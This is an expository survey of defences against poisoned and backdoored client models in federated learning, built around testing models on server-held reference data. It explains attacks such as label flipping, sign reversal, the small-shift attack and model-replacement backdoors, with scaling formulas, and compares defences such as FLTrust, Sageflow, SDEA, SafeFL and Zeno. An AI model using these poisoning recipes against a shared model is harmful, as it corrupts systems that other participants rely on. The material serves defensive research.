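# Detecting poisoned models in federated learning by testing them on server-held reference data

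## How a client can poison a federated model

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay spread across many devices or institutions. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own private data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies. According to *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Google has used the method for next-word prediction on its Gboard keyboard, and Apple has used it for Siri.

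The server never sees how a client produced its copy of the model. A client can therefore send a poisoned model, one whose training data or parameters somebody has altered to harm the merged model. In one family of defences, the server runs each submitted model on a reference set, which is data the server holds itself, and checks for warning signs such as many errors, low confidence or an unusual mix of predicted classes. Which attacks these tests must catch depends on what a client can send.

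### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, which amounts to a long list of numbers, the parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ starts from $w_t$ and makes a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples, adjusting the parameters a little at each step to reduce its error. It sends back the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes a weighted average:

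$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of clients picked for the round and $n$ is the total number of examples they hold. In one of McMahan and colleagues' set-ups, every client held 600 images and the server picked ten clients a round, so each client's model counted for a tenth of the average. The average becomes the starting point for the next round.

The data stay on the device because they are private. McMahan and colleagues were thinking of the photos on a phone and everything its owner types, including passwords. This privacy also prevents the server from checking the data. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* that the systems of the time did not check the training either. Their attacker has complete control of one or a few clients: the local data, the training procedure, and the final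 parameters, which the attacker can edit by hand before sending. The attacker can also change tactics from round to round, but cannot control the averaging or other clients' training.

Some systems also use secure aggregation, which cryptographically hides each client's update from the server and reveals only the sum. The attacks below work with or without secure aggregation, but testing individual models requires a server that can see each one.

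### What a malicious client can send

Untargeted attacks aim to lower the merged model's overall accuracy. The simplest is label flipping, in which the client trains as instructed but on wrong labels. In *Sageflow*, their 2021 defence, Park, Han and colleagues relabelled every example of class $i$ as class $i+1$, so that a handwritten 3 went into training as a 4.

A client can also edit the model's parameters instead of its training data. In the same experiments, Park and colleagues had malicious clients train a model $w$ and then send $-0.1w$, which reverses every sign and cuts every value to a tenth. If four-fifths of the clients return roughly $w$ and one-fifth return $-0.1w$, the merged model is $0.8w - 0.02w = 0.78w$, so the attack shrinks the whole model by more than a fifth each round. The experiments included tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes.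 With a fifth of the clients malicious, plain averaging ended at 58.02% accuracy under label flipping and at 10.00%, no better than guessing, under the reversed-sign attack.

Random noise is cruder still. Jiang and colleagues replaced each parameter with a number drawn at random between −1 and 1.

A careful attacker makes much smaller changes. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) exploits the fact that honest models differ from one another. The attacker trains honestly on the clients it controls and uses those models to estimate, for each parameter $j$, the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ across all clients. Every malicious client then submits $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, with $z$ small enough that some honest clients' values lie further from the mean. With 24 malicious clients out of 50, the attacker needs only two honest clients beyond the shifted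 value to make it the median, and a table of the normal distribution gives $z = 1.75$. No single parameter looks unusual, but the attack does harm because every malicious model shifts all the parameters in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues include this attack in their tests but describe it as adding small Gaussian noise. Such noise would do less harm, because independent noise, unlike a shared shift, tends to cancel out in an average.

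A backdoor attack aims to make the merged model work normally except on inputs the attacker chooses. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained an image classifier to label cars with racing stripes as birds while still classifying other pictures correctly. Other backdoors depend on a trigger, such as a fixed pattern of pixels that the attacker adds to an image. Backdoors are the hardest kind of poisoning for the server to notice because a reference set will rarely contain the striped cars or the trigger.

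Simply training on mislabelled cars does little in federated learning, because the honest clients' models dilute the effect and the merged model soon forgets it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got round this by scaling, in an attack they call model replacement. Suppose $m$ clients take part with equal weight and the attacker wants the merged model to become $X$. The attacker submits

$$w_t + m\,(X - w_t)$$

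The averaging divides the attacker's change by $m$, which leaves $X - w_t$. Late in training the honest clients' changes roughly cancel out, so the new merged model is close to $X$. In the experiments the server took smaller steps than plain averaging does, so the attacker had to scale by 100 even though only ten clients took part in each round. After one malicious client took part in a single round, accuracy on the backdoor images rose immediately to almost 100%, then declined gradually over later rounds. Accuracy on ordinary images did not fall. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 clients, 8 malicious clients that scaled their changes had the same effect as 400 that only poisoned their data.

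A hundredfold change is easy to notice if anyone measures it. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic than having malicious clients submit unscaled backdoored models over many rounds. With this slower method, however, the backdoor may fade if only one client is working at it.

### Skewed client data

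Poisoned models would be easier to spot if honest clients sent similar models, but they often don't, because their data differ. Researchers call such data non-IID, short for "not independent and identically distributed"; a plainer term is skewed client data.

McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case of uneven client data that researchers still copy. They sorted the handwritten digits in MNIST by label, divided them into 200 blocks of 300 images and gave two blocks to each of 100 clients, so most clients had images of only two of the ten digits. FedAvg still worked, but more slowly. In one configuration, the merged model needed 20 rounds to reach 99% accuracy when the images were shuffled evenly among the clients, and 229 rounds when they were sorted. Park and colleagues also gave each client two classes. In *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026)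 call the two-label split pathological and warn that, even with this split, MNIST is easy enough that a method can look better than it is.

Another common method divides each class among the clients in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the split is. A large $\alpha$ gives every client a similar mix of classes. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9, while Jiang and colleagues used 0.01, which tends to put nearly all of a class on one or two clients.

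An honest client might hold only 3s and 8s. It starts from a model that can recognise all ten digits and trains it for several passes on those two. The resulting model will be biased towards 3 and 8, and may well misclassify a 5 as one or the other. It makes many errors on a balanced set of digits, and its parameters have moved away from those of the other clients' models. Averaging corrects this because the other models are biased in other directions. Bagdasaryan and colleagues concluded from this that, to benefit from diverse data, a server should, by design, accept models that have low accuracy and lie far from the current merged model.

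### Why comparing clients with one another falls short

The best-known defences need no data at the server. They compare the submitted models and discard outliers or reduce their influence. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes four. The median rule takes the middle value of each parameter across clients. Trimmed mean drops the few largest and smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest. Krum measures the distances between whole models and keeps the one closest to its neighbours. Bulyan applies Krum repeatedly to choose a group of models, then takes a trimmed average of the group.

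Each rule uses the majority of clients as its standard for what is normal, so it stops working once attackers are the majority. Krum's guarantee for $m$ models holds only while fewer than $(m-2)/2$ are malicious, and Bulyan's only up to $(m-3)/4$. With 30 clients, Krum tolerates at most 13 malicious ones and Bulyan at most 6.

Because the server selects clients at random, attackers can exceed these limits in some rounds even if their share of all clients is below them. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round. Krum can tolerate three malicious models among ten, but about one round in nine will include four or more. Park and colleagues note that slow devices can make this worse, because if the server ignores late models, attackers may make up a higher share of those that remain.

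Jiang and colleagues tested the median rule and Bulyan far outside their guarantees. They made 90% of 30 clients malicious, an extreme assumption that neither rule was designed for, and had them use seven kinds of attack at once. On MNIST with evenly shuffled data, Bulyan's accuracy fell to 9.73%, about the same as guessing, while the median rule reached 75.69%. With skewed data, the median rule's accuracy fell to 64.04%. On a set of traffic-sign photographs with 43 classes, both rules scored below 1% whether the data were skewed or not. Plain averaging without any attack scored above 97% on both datasets. The median rule probably kept some of its accuracy on MNIST partly because several of the attacks leave most parameters close to honest values.

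Attackers don't need a majority if honest clients disagree enough. The attack by Baruch and colleagues shifts each parameter by a number of standard deviations, so the more the honest models vary, the further the attacker can move it without standing out. They ran their experiments on evenly distributed data, which ought to favour the defences. But with 20% of clients malicious and a shift of one standard deviation, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 66% lower than in training without an attack under Krum, 52% lower under Bulyan and 45% lower under trimmed mean. Under plain averaging it was only 28% lower. Krum did worst because it adopts one client's model whole, and it selected the malicious model, which was near the centre of the spread.

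Park and colleagues gave each client data from two classes and tested a rule built on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted models. Against the reversed-sign attack, with a fifth of the clients malicious, the rule kept 95.9% accuracy on MNIST but only 16.43% on CIFAR-10. A rule of this type can therefore fail even when attackers are well short of a majority. Because every client had skewed data, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of skew from that of a harder task and a larger network.

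In all these cases, the server judges the clients' models against one another, so malicious clients can shift the standard. If the server instead tests each model on reference data, neither the result for one model nor a fixed limit on it changes when the other 29 are malicious. The server needs suitable data, which can be public, hand-labelled or synthetic, and a measurement that separates poisoned models from honest ones. In the 90% experiment, Jiang and colleagues also ran two older rules that use server-held data, with a reference set of only about six images. On MNIST, both did worse than the median.

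### Softmax, confidence and prediction entropy

Much of what the server can measure starts from the probabilities that a classifier assigns to the classes. For each input, a model with $K$ classes first computes $K$ raw scores, $z_1$ to $z_K$. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

$$p_q = \frac{e^{z_q}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{z_r}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence in the prediction.

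Confidence uses one number out of $K$. Prediction entropy uses them all and expresses how widely the model spreads its bets on one input:

$$H = -\sum_{q=1}^{K} p_q \ln p_q$$

Entropy is near zero when the model puts almost all the probability on one class and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With ten classes, a model that gives 0.91 to one class and 0.01 to each of the others has an entropy of 0.50, while a model that gives 0.10 to every class has an entropy of 2.30. Two models with the same confidence can have different entropies. If both give 0.5 to the top class, the entropy is 0.69 when one other class gets the remaining 0.5 and 1.79 when the other nine classes split it evenly.

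Park and colleagues score a client by averaging this entropy over all examples in the reference set. The calculation uses no labels, so it doesn't measure whether the favoured class is correct. A model trained on flipped labels to classify every 3 as a 4 can assign a probability of 0.91 to the 4 and get the same entropy, 0.50, as an honest client's model that assigns 0.91 to the 3.

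## The data the server tests models on

The data available to a server limit what it can measure. The server needs labels to count a model's errors but not to compute entropy. In both cases, honest models have to behave normally on the data, or the test will flag the wrong clients. Researchers disagree about how closely the reference set must resemble the clients' own data, and the sets they have tried range from a random slice of the training set to photographs of pedestrians.

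### Testing models or training a reference update

Instead of testing the submitted models on its data, a server can train on the data itself and check whether the clients' models moved in the same direction as its own. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong introduced in 2021, does this. In each round the server starts from the merged model $w_t$, trains on its own small dataset and records the resulting change in the parameters, $g_0$. Client $k$'s change is $g_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. The client's score is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, with negative values set to zero:

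$$\text{score}_k = \max\left(0,\ \frac{g_k \cdot g_0}{\lVert g_k\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

A client gets a score close to 1, and more weight in the average, if its change points the same way as the server's. It scores zero and is left out of the average if its change is at right angles to the server's or points away from it.

FLTrust compares the change in each client's model with the change the server gets by training on its own data, and doesn't use the client model's predictions. The server needs labeled data for this training. A test set only has to make poisoned models look different from honest ones, but FLTrust's data must produce a change that honest clients' changes resemble. An honest client with only 3s and 8s may move its model in quite a different direction from a server that trains on all ten digits. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou,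 Wang and colleagues (2025) call it unrealistic to assume that the server's data reflect the overall distribution of the clients' data.

Park and colleagues compared FLTrust with their own defence, Sageflow, which checks each model's loss and entropy. They gave both the same reference data, used the reversed-sign attack and let some models arrive late. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, FLTrust reached 86.56% accuracy and Sageflow 86.54% when the reference set had equal numbers from each class. With an uneven reference set, FLTrust fell to 81.5% and Sageflow to 85.6%. A server that knew which clients were malicious would have reached 86.91%. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust did no better than guessing, even with a balanced reference set, while Sageflow reached 66.48%. Park and colleagues attribute this to the harder dataset and the extreme skew.

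DiverseFL, a 2020 defence by Prakash and Avestimehr, handles skew by checking each client's update against a separate reference. Each client sends the server a sample of its data, and the server trains on that sample to estimate what the client's update should look like. When Park and colleagues had each client share 2% of its data, DiverseFL came within 0.13 percentage points of Sageflow on MNIST and within one point on Fashion-MNIST. But private data leave the device, the server has to keep track of which sample came from which client, and a malicious client can send a corrupted sample to match its corrupted model.

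### A clean sample of the same data

The easiest reference set to use is a random sample of the data the clients train on. Park and colleagues took 2% of the training images for the server and divided the other 98% among the clients. The server's images have labels, so it can measure loss as well as entropy, and they are similar to the images that honest clients' models were trained on.

Park and colleagues call this "public data", but their experiment uses a random sample, which is better than most public data because it has the same mix of classes and the same kind of images as all the clients' data combined. A real server would struggle to get such a sample, since the clients' data stay on their devices. *GuardFed* (2025), which defends models trained on tabular data, says that collecting a large enough validation set on a single server is often infeasible.

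Papers disagree about whether a server could obtain suitable medical data. Park and colleagues argue that data centres usually have some public data and that many countries release anonymous medical data for research. Their experiment used 317 chest X-rays in three classes (normal, Covid-19 and viral pneumonia). The server took 15 images, five per class, and ten devices, one of them malicious, shared the remaining 236 training images. Of the four methods compared, only Sageflow withstood both label flipping and the reversed-sign attack. The result is encouraging, but the test set had only 66 images, so each image accounted for 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The server's images also came from the same small collection as the clients'. If a hospital relied on another country's X-rays, the machines and patients might differ from its own. *Self-Driven Entropy Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust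 Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) lists medicine and fraud detection as fields where suitable samples are hard to collect. Someone would also have to label any samples the server obtained.

### Public data from a related domain

If the server can't get the clients' kind of data, it may find another dataset with the same classes but different-looking images. Huang and colleagues tested how much this difference matters by training clients on MNIST while the server held one of three other collections of digits: USPS, which is also handwritten; SVHN, which has house numbers cropped from street photographs; and a set of synthetic digits.

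They compared FLTrust, Sageflow and their own defence, SDEA, which adjusts the clients' weights until the merged model makes confident and varied predictions. They used six attacks: two kinds of label flipping, random noise, the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues, and two attacks that change a model as much as possible while keeping it about as close to the honest models as those are to each other. Either 20% or 40% of clients were malicious, and the data had one of two degrees of skew (Dirichlet parameters 0.5 and 0.3). This gives 24 settings for each digit dataset, and the table shows the lowest and highest MNIST accuracy across them.

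| Server's data | FLTrust | Sageflow | SDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS | 9.80–87.33% | 94.33–99.32% | 98.69–99.35% |
| SVHN | 11.35–97.01% | 96.88–99.32% | 98.59–99.27% |
| Synthetic digits | 51.87–96.69% | 92.57–99.26% | 97.70–99.23% |

With USPS, FLTrust's accuracy fell to either 11.35% or 9.80% in half of the settings. Those are the scores of a model that gives the same answer for every image, since 1,135 of MNIST's 10,000 test images are ones and 980 are zeros. USPS gave FLTrust its worst results even though it looks more like MNIST than the other two collections do, so visual mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

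Huang and colleagues write that defences which rely on related data degrade seriously when the domain shifts. Their table supports this for FLTrust but only partly for Sageflow. Sageflow's low scores all came from one attack, where malicious clients randomly change half their labels to other classes. Under that attack, with 20% of clients malicious and the milder skew, Sageflow scored 98.78% with SVHN and 92.57% with synthetic digits. (The paper's text gives 96.70% and 89.51% for this comparison.) Under the other five attacks, it never fell below 98.10%. Sageflow probably did worse under the label-changing attack because it relies on loss to catch flipped labels. Honest models also make errors on unfamiliar digits, which narrows the gap between them and a client that trained on half-correct labels.

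Nguyen and colleagues warned that MNIST is easy, which also makes it hard to judge how much the reference data help. In the same 24 settings, DnC, a rule that compares clients with one another and needs no data at the server, scored between 98.43% and 99.00%. SDEA beat it by a few tenths of a percentage point in most settings. Huang and colleagues fixed the random seed and averaged the last five rounds, so their figures don't show how much results would vary between runs.

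### Unrelated images without labels

SDEA can also work with images unrelated to the task. It checks whether predictions are confident, not whether they are correct, so the images don't need labels or any classes in common with the clients' data. In principle, any large public image collection would work.

Huang and colleagues compared four server datasets in experiments on CIFAR-10, whose classes are animals and vehicles, with 20% of clients malicious. Averaged over six attacks, accuracy was 67.7% when the server used Tiny-ImageNet, small photographs of 200 kinds of object, and 67.6% when it used Market1501, photographs of pedestrians. Accuracy was 64.9% with SVHN, photographs of house numbers, and 63.4% with synthetic digits.

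Tiny-ImageNet is partly related to CIFAR-10, because it includes cats, dogs and cars. The pedestrian images are stronger evidence that unrelated data can work, because no CIFAR-10 class describes them and they worked just as well. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results with digits to a lack of variety, since digits look much more alike than street scenes do. DnC, which uses no reference data, averaged 64.6% on the same attacks. SDEA averaged about three points more than DnC with varied photographs, but no more with digits.

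On MNIST, SDEA did as well when the server tested models on photographs as when it used digits. It scored at least 98.48% in every setting with Tiny-ImageNet and at least 97.50% with pedestrian images. But Huang and colleagues report that the method fails if the server uses random noise, because the models' outputs on noise are uninformative.

### Generated data

A server that lacks suitable test data can generate it. In *SD-CSFL* (2026), Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues did this with Stable Diffusion V2, which produces images from written descriptions. They refined the descriptions with ChatGPT-3.5 and generated 14,523 pictures of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 20,475 pictures of 525 bird species, an average of 39 per species. The server needs no client data for this, and each picture is labelled with the class in its description. Their defence scores clients by prediction entropy and flags those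 with unusually high or low scores.

The descriptions asked for non-photorealistic images with exaggerated artistic effects and bold brushstrokes. Alharbi and colleagues reason that a stylised frog is still recognisable as a frog, so an honest model's entropy stays steady, while a poisoned model reacts more erratically to the unfamiliar style.

They also ran the defence with real CIFAR-10 images held back from the clients. The real images gave slightly better accuracy, which they attribute to a closer match with the data the clients trained on and the merged model has to classify. A closer match should help because an honest model's entropy on a real photograph reflects how well it has learned the task, whereas its entropy on a painting also depends on how well it classifies paintings. The result does not fit well with the argument for stylising, because the synthetic set should have given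 better accuracy if brushstrokes exposed poisoned models better than photographs do. The advantage of the synthetic set is that a server can obtain it without asking anyone for data.

Generated sets can contain more images of some classes than others. To correct for this, Alharbi and colleagues draw each image with a weight of $1/c_k$, where $c_k$ is the number of images in class $k$, so that every class appears about equally often. Without this step, accuracy was lower and less stable under two backdoor attacks, and the backdoors worked more often.

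To check privacy, they measured how similar the synthetic images were to the real ones. The cosine similarity was 0.003, compared with 0.571 between CIFAR-10 and a 5,000-image subset of it. The low figure is unsurprising for paintings, and generating the images without client data is a stronger guarantee of privacy. The approach depends on a generator that can produce examples of the classes. Stable Diffusion can draw a frog, but it may be of little use for a rare disease or a bank's transaction records.

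Dou and colleagues need no outside generator. In SafeFL, the server derives its test data from the history of the merged model. It stores the merged models from the first 25 rounds (30 for two of the five datasets) and looks for a small artificial dataset that would have caused the same changes. Suppose $w_a$ and $w_{a+15}$ are two stored models, 15 rounds apart. The server starts from $w_a$, trains for 15 steps on its current artificial inputs $X$ and labels $Y$, and arrives at a model $\hat{w}$. It then adjusts $X$ and $Y$ by gradient descent to reduce

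$$\lVert \hat{w} - w_{a+15} \rVert^2$$

and repeats this with other starting points, between 5,000 and 10,000 times. The result is 100 labelled examples, which the server keeps for the rest of training. They needn't look like the clients' data. On Tiny-ImageNet there are twice as many classes as examples, so the set can't contain even one typical picture of each.

SafeFL's weak point is the first 25 rounds, when the test data don't exist yet. In those rounds, the server groups the submitted models by similarity and averages only the largest group, assuming that most clients are honest. If malicious clients form the largest group, they shape the merged models and, through them, the data the server later uses to test every client's model. SafeFL therefore relies on an honest majority at the start, which testing on reference data should make unnecessary.

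Clients can also supply the generator. In the *FedGuard* defence of Chelli, Prigent and colleagues (2023), which is distinct from Jiang and colleagues' defence of the same name, each client trains a conditional variational autoencoder on its own data alongside the shared model. One of the autoencoder's two networks compresses examples, and the other, the decoder, learns to generate new examples of a requested class. The client sends the decoder to the server with its model. The server uses all the decoders to generate labelled examples, tests every model on them and leaves out those that do badly. This gives the server data close to the clients' own without the originals leaving their devices. Every client has to do more training and send more data, although Chelli and colleagues say this overhead can be tuned. A malicious client can presumably also send a bad decoder.

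*A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (2024) describes a 2020 defence in which a generative network reconstructs training data from the clients' updates and the server rejects clients whose accuracy falls below a fixed threshold. Reconstructing this data comes close to the exposure of clients' data that federated learning is supposed to prevent.

*GuardFed* uses a Gaussian copula to generate tables of records. This statistical method models the distribution of each column, such as age or income, and the correlations between columns, then draws new rows that follow both. Fitting the copula requires real records, so it can enlarge a small sample but not replace one.

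### How much data the server needs

On MNIST, 2% of the 60,000 training images is 1,200. Park and colleagues also varied the amount on Fashion-MNIST, which is the same size. The defence worked as well with 1% (600 images) as with 6%, but became noticeably less robust with 0.03% (18 images). In this experiment, the server got its images by having every device send in part of its data. The objections that Park and colleagues raise against DiverseFL also apply to this method. For the X-rays, they considered five images per class the fewest that could give reasonable estimates of entropy and loss.

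More data also mean more work. Park and colleagues give the cost per round as

$$O(n_{\text{pub}} \cdot |w| \cdot K)$$

where $n_{\text{pub}}$ is the number of reference examples, $|w|$ the number of parameters in the model and $K$ the number of models to test. Doubling any one of them doubles the work. With 1,200 images and 20 clients per round, the server makes 24,000 forward passes, each of which runs one image through one model. In the same round, the 20 clients each go through 588 images five times, for a total of 58,800 training steps on single images. A training step costs roughly three times as much as a forward pass, because the client also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The server's testing therefore adds about 14% to the total computation, though it all falls on one machine. The geometric-median rule is cheaper by a factor of $n_{\text{pub}}$, since it only compares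 parameters.

The other defences vary widely in how much computation they need. SafeFL tests 100 models on 100 examples each round, which takes 10,000 passes. It generates those examples only once, which for CIFAR-10 takes 5,000 repetitions of 15 training steps. Alharbi and colleagues' defence would need about 436,000 passes to run all 14,523 pictures through 30 clients' models. They report that it takes 19.45 seconds per round, compared with 37.06 for FLAME, which groups clients by similarity and adds noise, and 0.02 for a rule that only adjusts the learning rate. The 19.45 seconds don't include generating the pictures, which the server does once, before training begins.

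## Error and loss on labelled reference data

If the reference data have labels, the simplest test is to count how many examples a submitted model gets wrong. A model that misclassifies 12 of 100 reference images has an error rate of 12%. This treats a near miss and a confident blunder alike. Loss also takes the model's confidence into account. For classifiers the usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for one example is

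$$\ell = -\ln p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct class $y$. The server averages this over the reference set.

Unlike entropy, loss can expose flipped labels. On a picture of a 3, an honest model that gives the 3 a probability of 0.91 has a loss of 0.09. A model trained to label 3s as 4s might give the 3 a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61. That is twice the loss of a model that gives all ten digits the same probability (2.30).

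### Comparing merged models with and without a client

An honest client with only two classes can submit a model that makes many errors and still improves the merged model. The server can allow for this by testing the merged model instead of the client's. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted the idea from an older defence that removes harmful training examples. For each client, the server merges all the models to get $A$, then merges all except that client's to get $B$. It measures the error rates of both on the reference set and computes

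$$\text{error impact} = E_A - E_B$$

A client's impact is positive if the merged model makes more errors with the client than without it. The server removes the $c$ clients with the largest impact. It has to know $c$, an upper limit on the number of malicious clients, in advance. A second version uses loss instead of the error rate, and a third removes every client that either of the first two would remove.

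Fang and colleagues tested these defences on MNIST with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and 100 reference images. The attacker estimates which way training would move each parameter, then submits models that push it the other way and are adapted to the server's merging rule. The table gives the merged model's error rate, so lower is better.

| Merging rule | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Reject by error | Reject by loss | Reject by either |
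|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Loss worked better than error rate, probably because 100 images are too few to measure such small effects by counting mistakes. The error rate can only change in steps of one percentage point, and leaving out one client in a hundred will often change no predictions, so many clients tie. Loss changes whenever the predicted probabilities do. With the median rule, rejecting clients by error rate was worse than rejecting none, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the removal of honest models.

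Leaving out one client at a time also works badly when malicious clients submit near-copies of the same model, as they do in the attack on Krum. If the server leaves out the malicious model that Krum chose, Krum may well choose another copy, in which case the merged model hardly changes. That probably explains much of the 48% error rate that remained even with both tests.

The comparison also takes a lot of computation, since with 100 clients the server has to build and test 101 merged models each round. Fang and colleagues warn that these defences make the merged model slower to adapt to new data, because a client that holds such data can look malicious.

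### Scoring the change in loss

It is cheaper to apply each client's update on its own and see whether the loss falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, did this for distributed training in which each client sends a gradient, the direction in which its loss rises fastest, and the server takes a step the opposite way. If $x$ is the current model, $u$ the client's gradient and $\gamma$ the step size, the score is

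$$\text{Score}(u) = f_r(x) - f_r(x - \gamma u) - \rho\,\lVert u\rVert^2$$

Here $f_r$ is the loss on a few reference examples. The first two terms measure how much the update lowers this loss. The last term penalises large updates, which do more damage if the server accepts them by mistake, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. The server ranks the clients by score, drops the lowest $b$ and averages the updates from the rest. It must set $b$ to at least the number of malicious clients.

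The server draws new reference examples each round after the updates have arrived, so an attacker can't tailor an update to them. In experiments on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, Xie and colleagues used only four images a round, and even one worked. When 12 of the 20 clients trained on flipped labels, Zeno did much better than plain averaging, the median rule or Krum. When 12 clients sent reversed gradients instead, Zeno was the only one of the four methods that did not diverge.

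Zeno's guarantee requires the reference loss to equal the clients' overall loss on average. Xie and colleagues also tested Zeno with skewed client data, but in that test the server could draw on the entire training set. They had volunteer computing in mind, where a coordinator hands out the data, unlike in federated learning.

Ranking also requires several updates to compare. Some systems are asynchronous, meaning that the server changes the model as soon as any one client replies. For these, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, replaced the ranking with a fixed threshold. In the basic version, Zeno+, the server computes its own gradient $v$ on the reference data, rescales the client's gradient to the same length, and accepts it if the score is at least $-\gamma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ sets how much leeway a client gets. Zeno++ saves time by approximating the fall in loss from the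 two gradients. If $g$ is the rescaled client gradient, the server accepts it when

$$\gamma\,(v \cdot g) - \rho\,\lVert g\rVert^2 \ge -\gamma\epsilon$$

Because $g$ and $v$ have the same length, this simplifies to a condition on the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$\cos\theta \ge \frac{\rho}{\gamma} - \frac{\epsilon}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

Zeno++ therefore essentially tests an update's direction, much as FLTrust does, but it accepts or rejects the update instead of weighting it. Its guarantee also assumes that the reference data are close to the training data. The bound on the final error includes a term for the gap between the server's gradient and the clients' overall gradient, so a poor match allows more error.

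A fixed threshold on loss can miss crude attacks. Park and colleagues ran their reversed-sign attack against a version of Zeno+ that waits for all clients. On MNIST, the model reached 24.09% accuracy with this defence and 22.16% with plain averaging. Early in training, the poisoned models' losses were no higher than those of honest models.

### Giving high-loss models less weight

The server doesn't have to choose between keeping a model and discarding it. After an entropy check, Sageflow gives each remaining client a weight that falls as its loss rises. If client $k$ has $n_k$ training examples and its model has loss $F_k$ on the reference set, its weight is

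$$\beta_k = \frac{n_k / F_k^{\,\delta}}{\sum_j n_j / F_j^{\,\delta}}$$

The exponent $\delta$ controls how strongly loss matters. At $\delta = 0$, loss has no effect and the formula reduces to FedAvg.

Suppose three clients have equal amounts of data and their models have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 5. FedAvg gives each a third of the weight. With $\delta = 1$, the server divides 1 by each loss to get 2, 1.67 and 0.2, which add up to 3.87. The weights are then 52%, 43% and 5%. With $\delta = 2$, the third client's weight falls to 0.6%, while the other two get 59% and 41%, which widens the gap between them. A higher $\delta$ suppresses bad models more, but it also magnifies differences between honest clients, some of which come only from skewed data.

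Small weights add up when there are many malicious clients. If one honest model has a loss of 0.5 and nine poisoned models each have a loss of 5, the poisoned models together get 47% of the weight at $\delta = 1$ and 8% at $\delta = 2$. The formula also relies on each client to report $n_k$ truthfully. A malicious client could presumably make up for a high loss by claiming more data, though this could not have affected Park and colleagues' experiments, because every device held the same number of examples.

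### Keeping only the low-loss group

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove high-loss models without knowing how many clients are malicious. The server computes every model's loss on the reference set and sorts the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. This method starts with one centre at the lowest loss and one at the highest, assigns each loss to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The server then averages the models in the low-loss group. For example, if three models have losses of 0.5, 0.6 and 5, it averages the first two.

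The test used ten clients with evenly shuffled data, and five of the clients were malicious from round 15 of 50. The attacks were label flipping, reversed updates and random noise. With the defence, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the attack began was between 64.89% and 65.48%, compared with 67.03% when nobody attacked. With plain averaging, it was between 1.94% and 31.78%.

Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several models, did just as well on CIFAR-10, although the server had to supply the number of malicious clients. On MNIST with flipped labels, it reached only 49.82%, against 98.41% for clustering. Kritharakis and colleagues explain that models trained on the same flipped labels can resemble one another more than honest models do, so a rule based on distance can choose the wrong models. The models trained on flipped labels still have a high loss on correctly labelled images.

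One malicious client could keep the clustering from detecting others by submitting a model with an extremely high loss. If a fourth client submits a model with a loss of 1,000, the centres start at 0.5 and 1,000, and the model with a loss of 5 ends up in the low-loss group. The experiments did not include such an attack, since each malicious client acted independently.

### Why one honest client can be enough

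If the server adopts the model with the lowest loss on the reference set, it will choose a poisoned model only if that model's loss is at least as low as every honest model's, however many clients are malicious. Such a model does little damage, as measured on the reference set.

Kritharakis and colleagues make this argument precise. Let $f$ be the true loss on the data that the merged model is meant for, let $f_S$ be the loss on the reference set, and suppose the two never differ by more than $d$ for any model. If $H$ is the set of honest clients in the round and $w_{t+1}$ is the lowest-loss model, then

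$$f(w_{t+1}) \le f_S(w_{t+1}) + d \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H} f_S(w_{t+1}^k) + d \le \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k\in H} f(w_{t+1}^k) + 2d$$

The middle step holds because the lowest loss among all the models can't exceed the average loss of the honest ones. The outer steps switch between true loss and reference loss, and each adds $d$ to the bound. Poisoned models don't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds however many there are, provided at least one client is honest.

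Zeno extends the reasoning to several updates. As long as the server keeps no more updates than there are honest clients, each update it keeps scores at least as high as the honest update of the same rank. For example, the third-ranked update scores at least as high as the third-best honest one, because malicious updates can push honest ones down the ranking only by outscoring them.

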